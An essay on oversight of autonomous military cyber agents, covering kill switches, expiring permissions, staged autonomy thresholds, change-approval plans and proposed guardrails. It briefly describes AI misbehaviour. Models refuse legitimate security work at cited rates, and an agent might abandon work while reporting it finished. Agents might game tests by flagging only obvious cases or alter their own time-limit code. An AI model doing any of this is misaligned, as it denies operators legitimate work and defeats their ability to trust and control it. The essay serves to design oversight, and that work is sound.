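Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state. It also recommends secure decommissioning, because an agent that an organisation has stopped using may still have working passwords. A kill switch also has to stop any agents that the first one started, and none of these measures help if the stop command can't reach the agent.

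One safeguard is to give the agent permissions that expire. Suppose its permission to isolate machines lasts 10 minutes and a control server renews it every minute. If the connection fails, the agent can keep isolating machines for 10 minutes at most. If it is also limited to one machine every five minutes, it could isolate only two or three more.

If a defensive agent shuts down whenever it loses contact with its operators, an intruder could disable the defence by cutting the connection. The usual advice to stop and ask a person doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent can't ask anyone while it is out of contact. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to keep watching and recording and leave existing blocks in place, but take no new action.

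Offensive agents are harder to stop this way. An agent like ECHOTRIBBLE's may work on a system with no outside connection, so it would have to carry the software that enforces its time limit. Ordinary code could do this, but only if the agent couldn't alter that code or the clock. A short limit might also end a legitimate mission early, but an agent with one would be easier to justify than an agent with no limit.

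### One agent, from advice to servers

Suppose a supply base has 2,000 workstations and 40 servers, and its commander wants an agent that can isolate infected machines. These numbers are illustrative, but a real base could measure its own.

At first the agent only recommends which workstations to isolate, about five a day, and analysts judge each case before they see its recommendation. It can move to the next stage after 300 recommendations in a row without a mistake. This takes about two months and, by the 3/n rule, suggests an error rate below about 1%. An agent could pass this test by flagging only the most obvious infections, so it must also catch at least 57 of 60 intrusions that testers stage.

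Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of handling 300 cases without a mistake. The base could instead allow one mistake in 475 cases, which gives similar assurance but takes about three months.

At the second stage, the agent can isolate one workstation at a time. Ordinary code reconnects the workstation after 30 minutes unless an analyst extends the isolation. If the agent makes two wrong isolations in a week, it goes back to giving advice. With 35 isolations a week, an agent that is wrong 1% of the time would trigger this rule in about 5% of weeks. If its error rate rose to 10%, the rule would have about an 88% chance of catching it in the first week. A stricter rule would catch more unreliable agents but also interrupt reliable ones more often.

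*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) uses similar limits, which it calls budgets. An agent may make, for example, no more than ten unjustified responses in each simulated episode, with separate budgets for other kinds of disruption. For each kind, the total cost over the episode must satisfy

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

where c is the cost at each step and B is the budget. An agent that stays within one budget but exceeds another still fails. The paper recommends judging agents by how often they exceed their budgets, and handing over to people when a budget runs out. It treats a low rate as evidence that an agent is ready for use, without claiming a mathematical guarantee.

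The base can't collect evidence about servers as quickly. If a server needs isolating once a week, 300 real cases would take nearly six years to collect. Testers therefore stage 300 server incidents on a copy of the network, including approved maintenance that looks like an attack. Staged incidents are weaker evidence than real ones, so the base also limits the damage the agent can do. The agent can isolate only 20 approved servers, for five minutes at a time, and only while an officer is on duty to extend or cancel the isolation. Wrongly isolating a server that 400 people use would waste about 33 hours of their combined working time, compared with 200 hours if the isolation lasted half an hour. At one isolation a week and a 1% error rate, a wrongful isolation would happen about once every two years.

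| Stage | Condition for moving up | Condition for stepping back |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 300 correct recommendations in a row, and at least 57 of 60 staged intrusions caught | Suspend the agent if it misses more than 3 of 60 in a later test |
| Isolate one workstation | Three months without stepping back, and no wrong isolation in 300 staged server incidents | Two wrong isolations in a week, or any attempt to act outside the approved list |
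| Isolate one approved server | None, because a person handles anything more serious | One wrong isolation, one failed reconnection, or no officer on duty |

The agent also goes back to only giving advice whenever it can't read the schedule of approved maintenance, as *SecODD* recommends. A new version starts at the advice stage, though it can repeat the staged tests quickly. Returning to advice is only practical if the base still has enough analysts to do the work themselves, so the base shouldn't cut jobs to match all the labour the agent saves.

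This follows the Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) advice to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The US Army is also gradually expanding its agents' permissions, but it does not appear to have published measurable conditions for granting or withdrawing them.

### Permission for future changes

Medical regulators can approve some software changes before manufacturers make them. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed manufacturers to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

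In the December 2024 version of this guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes. The manufacturer should say how often the changes will happen and whether the software will make them automatically. This allows continuous learning in principle, although the FDA suggests setting boundaries for it. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that can't resolve a new version's test failure records the failure and doesn't release the change.

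The tests compare each new version of a cyber agent with the original as well as with the previous version, because declines that look harmless in a single update can add up. If each version catches 1% fewer attacks than the one before, after 20 updates the agent catches 18% fewer than the original did.

A similar plan could let the supply base retrain its agent every week on new malware, as long as the agent still passed the old tests. The plan wouldn't let the agent start isolating a new kind of machine. The agent's notes could change the order in which it examines alerts, but not what it is allowed to do about them. The plan would settle in advance which kinds of learning need a new approval, which the Pentagon's testing rules leave unclear.

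The comparison with medicine fails in some important ways. A defender may never learn about an intruder the agent missed, whereas a hospital often finds out eventually whether a patient had the disease. Intruders also adapt, so a test that was adequate when officials approved the plan may be out of date a month later. The FDA recommends describing plans in public documents, but an armed force that did so might help its enemies. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face legal action from an outside regulator, while the Pentagon would supervise itself.

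Armed forces may also need to change software faster than an approval process allows. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that Army teams continuously scan new software for a command system as they add it and while soldiers use it. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division is testing the system, said the alternative "would take forever." Every application still goes through a technical review before soldiers use it. Continuous scanning is a sensible way to find known flaws in code, but it would reveal much less about changes in an agent's learned behaviour.

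### Eight guardrails for private operators

In August 2026, Just Security published eight proposed guardrails for companies that use AI in the new US programme of private cyber operations. The public could check very little, so the table lists each guardrail and how far a congressional committee or an inspector with access to secret information could check it from outside the programme.

| Proposed guardrail | Could an outsider check it? |
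|---|---|
| 1. Thorough testing on realistic, secure practice networks | Mostly, by repeating the tests, though it is hard to judge how realistic they are |
| 2. Certification by senior officials and political leaders, with the reasons sent to Congress | Yes, but only that it happened and what the reasons were |
| 3. Real-time monitoring | Mostly, by staging a forbidden action and seeing whether the monitor catches it |
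| 4. Built-in ways to intervene, restrict or shut down the AI, with training for operators | Mostly, in a demonstration, but less so for an agent out of contact |
| 5. Detailed, prompt and tamper-proof logs | Yes for tampering, less easily for missing records |
| 6. A narrower set of targets, where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk | Hardly, because this depends on secret intelligence and judgement |
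| 7. Stronger penalties for breaking contracts, negligence or recklessness | Yes for the contract terms, but enforcement depends on discovering a breach |
| 8. Stricter reporting of operations that exceed their limits, including to Congress | Partly, because an inspector would need other records to find an unreported case |

The logs are the most useful of these to an outsider. An inspector could compare them with a company's reports to find undisclosed operations, and could use them as evidence when imposing penalties. The sixth guardrail might prevent more harm than any other, but it would be the hardest to verify.

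The proposal doesn't call for an independent inspector, although Congress would receive the certification decisions and incident reports. It also has no rule for when a change to an AI system should require new tests or a new certificate, so a company could get approval for one version and then change the system's weights or stored notes. Requiring advance approval of changes would close much of this gap.

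### What caution costs

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much human review delays the response to an attack. It simulated different ways of responding to 73 attack cases over two days. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could isolate machines and close alerts by itself, it contained only 17, but its median time was 8.9 minutes. If an intruder took over another machine every five minutes, the extra delay of about 20 minutes would let them take over four more.

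Human review also required 76 reviews a day compared with 6, which at five minutes each is more than six hours of work instead of half an hour. But human review contained nearly twice as many attacks, partly because the model dismissed some real attacks as harmless. The simulation therefore doesn't show that approval always makes a defence less effective. It suggests that an organisation might let an agent isolate workstations while people keep checking the alerts it wants to close.

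In the simulation, the automatic system took 16 actions a day at an 80% confidence threshold, and 2 of them were wrong. Raising the threshold to 95% reduced this to 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 on average were wrong. The improvement is modest, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the adjustable confidence thresholds in Project Griffin. However, the simulation was short and tested only one set-up, so another model might respond better to a stricter threshold.

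Some safeguards make an agent less capable. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that language models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests to make systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Safety training meant to stop attackers was also blocking defenders. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an autonomous agent might leave the work undone and report that it had finished. Telling a model that it has authorisation may increase refusals. Attackers can use a model without this training, so the refusals hinder defenders more.

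Limiting what an automated defender can do doesn't always lower its performance. The constrained defender in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* caught 96.1% of attacks in one public dataset, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%, and did better overall than three recent alternatives. The paper does not present this as proof that the system is ready for use. On a live network with a million harmless events a day, that false-positive rate would produce 18,000 false alarms daily.

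Safeguards also take time to build and maintain. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes separating the part of an agent that reasons from the part that acts, lists delay, extra engineering and blocked legitimate work as drawbacks of its design. It describes blocked work as the most important of these, because people may switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them, as some did with overly strict antivirus software. A strict safeguard may therefore protect a network less than a milder one that people leave on.

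The advantage that caution gives less careful rivals is harder to measure. Dotterrer and colleagues note that one person can launch an automated attack with little infrastructure, whereas automated defence requires extensive testing and coordination. They warn that rules based on too little experience could be strict enough to give adversaries an advantage, or too loose to prevent harm. Eubank summarised the military's concern as "Speed wins, scale decides" at the U.S. Army's April exercise.

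Most of the safeguards, once built, do little to slow an agent. Checking a target against a list or writing to a protected log usually takes a fraction of a second, while human approval can take many minutes. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let an agent isolate a workstation without advance approval, but a poor reason to drop target lists or logs. Speed is a weaker reason to drop safeguards in offensive operations, because an army can usually choose when to attack.

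The same distinction could help if the Army loosens human control in wartime, as Breaking Defense reports it is considering. The Army could decide in peacetime which approvals it would drop and test its agents under those looser rules, while keeping the target lists, logs and expiring permissions in force.
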